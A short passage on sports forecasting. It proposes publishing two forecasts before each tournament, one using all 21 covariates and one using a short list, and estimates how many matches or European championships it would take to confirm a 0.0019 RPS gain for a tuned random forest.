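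The forecaster could test whether cutting covariates helped by publishing two forecasts before each tournament, one from all 21 covariates and one from the short list, and comparing their scores afterwards. In cross-validation, the short list lowered the tuned forest's RPS by 0.0019. If that gain is real and the two forecasts' win probabilities differ by two to four percentage points, the gain would reach twice its standard error after about 170 to 690 matches, or between three and 14 European championships.
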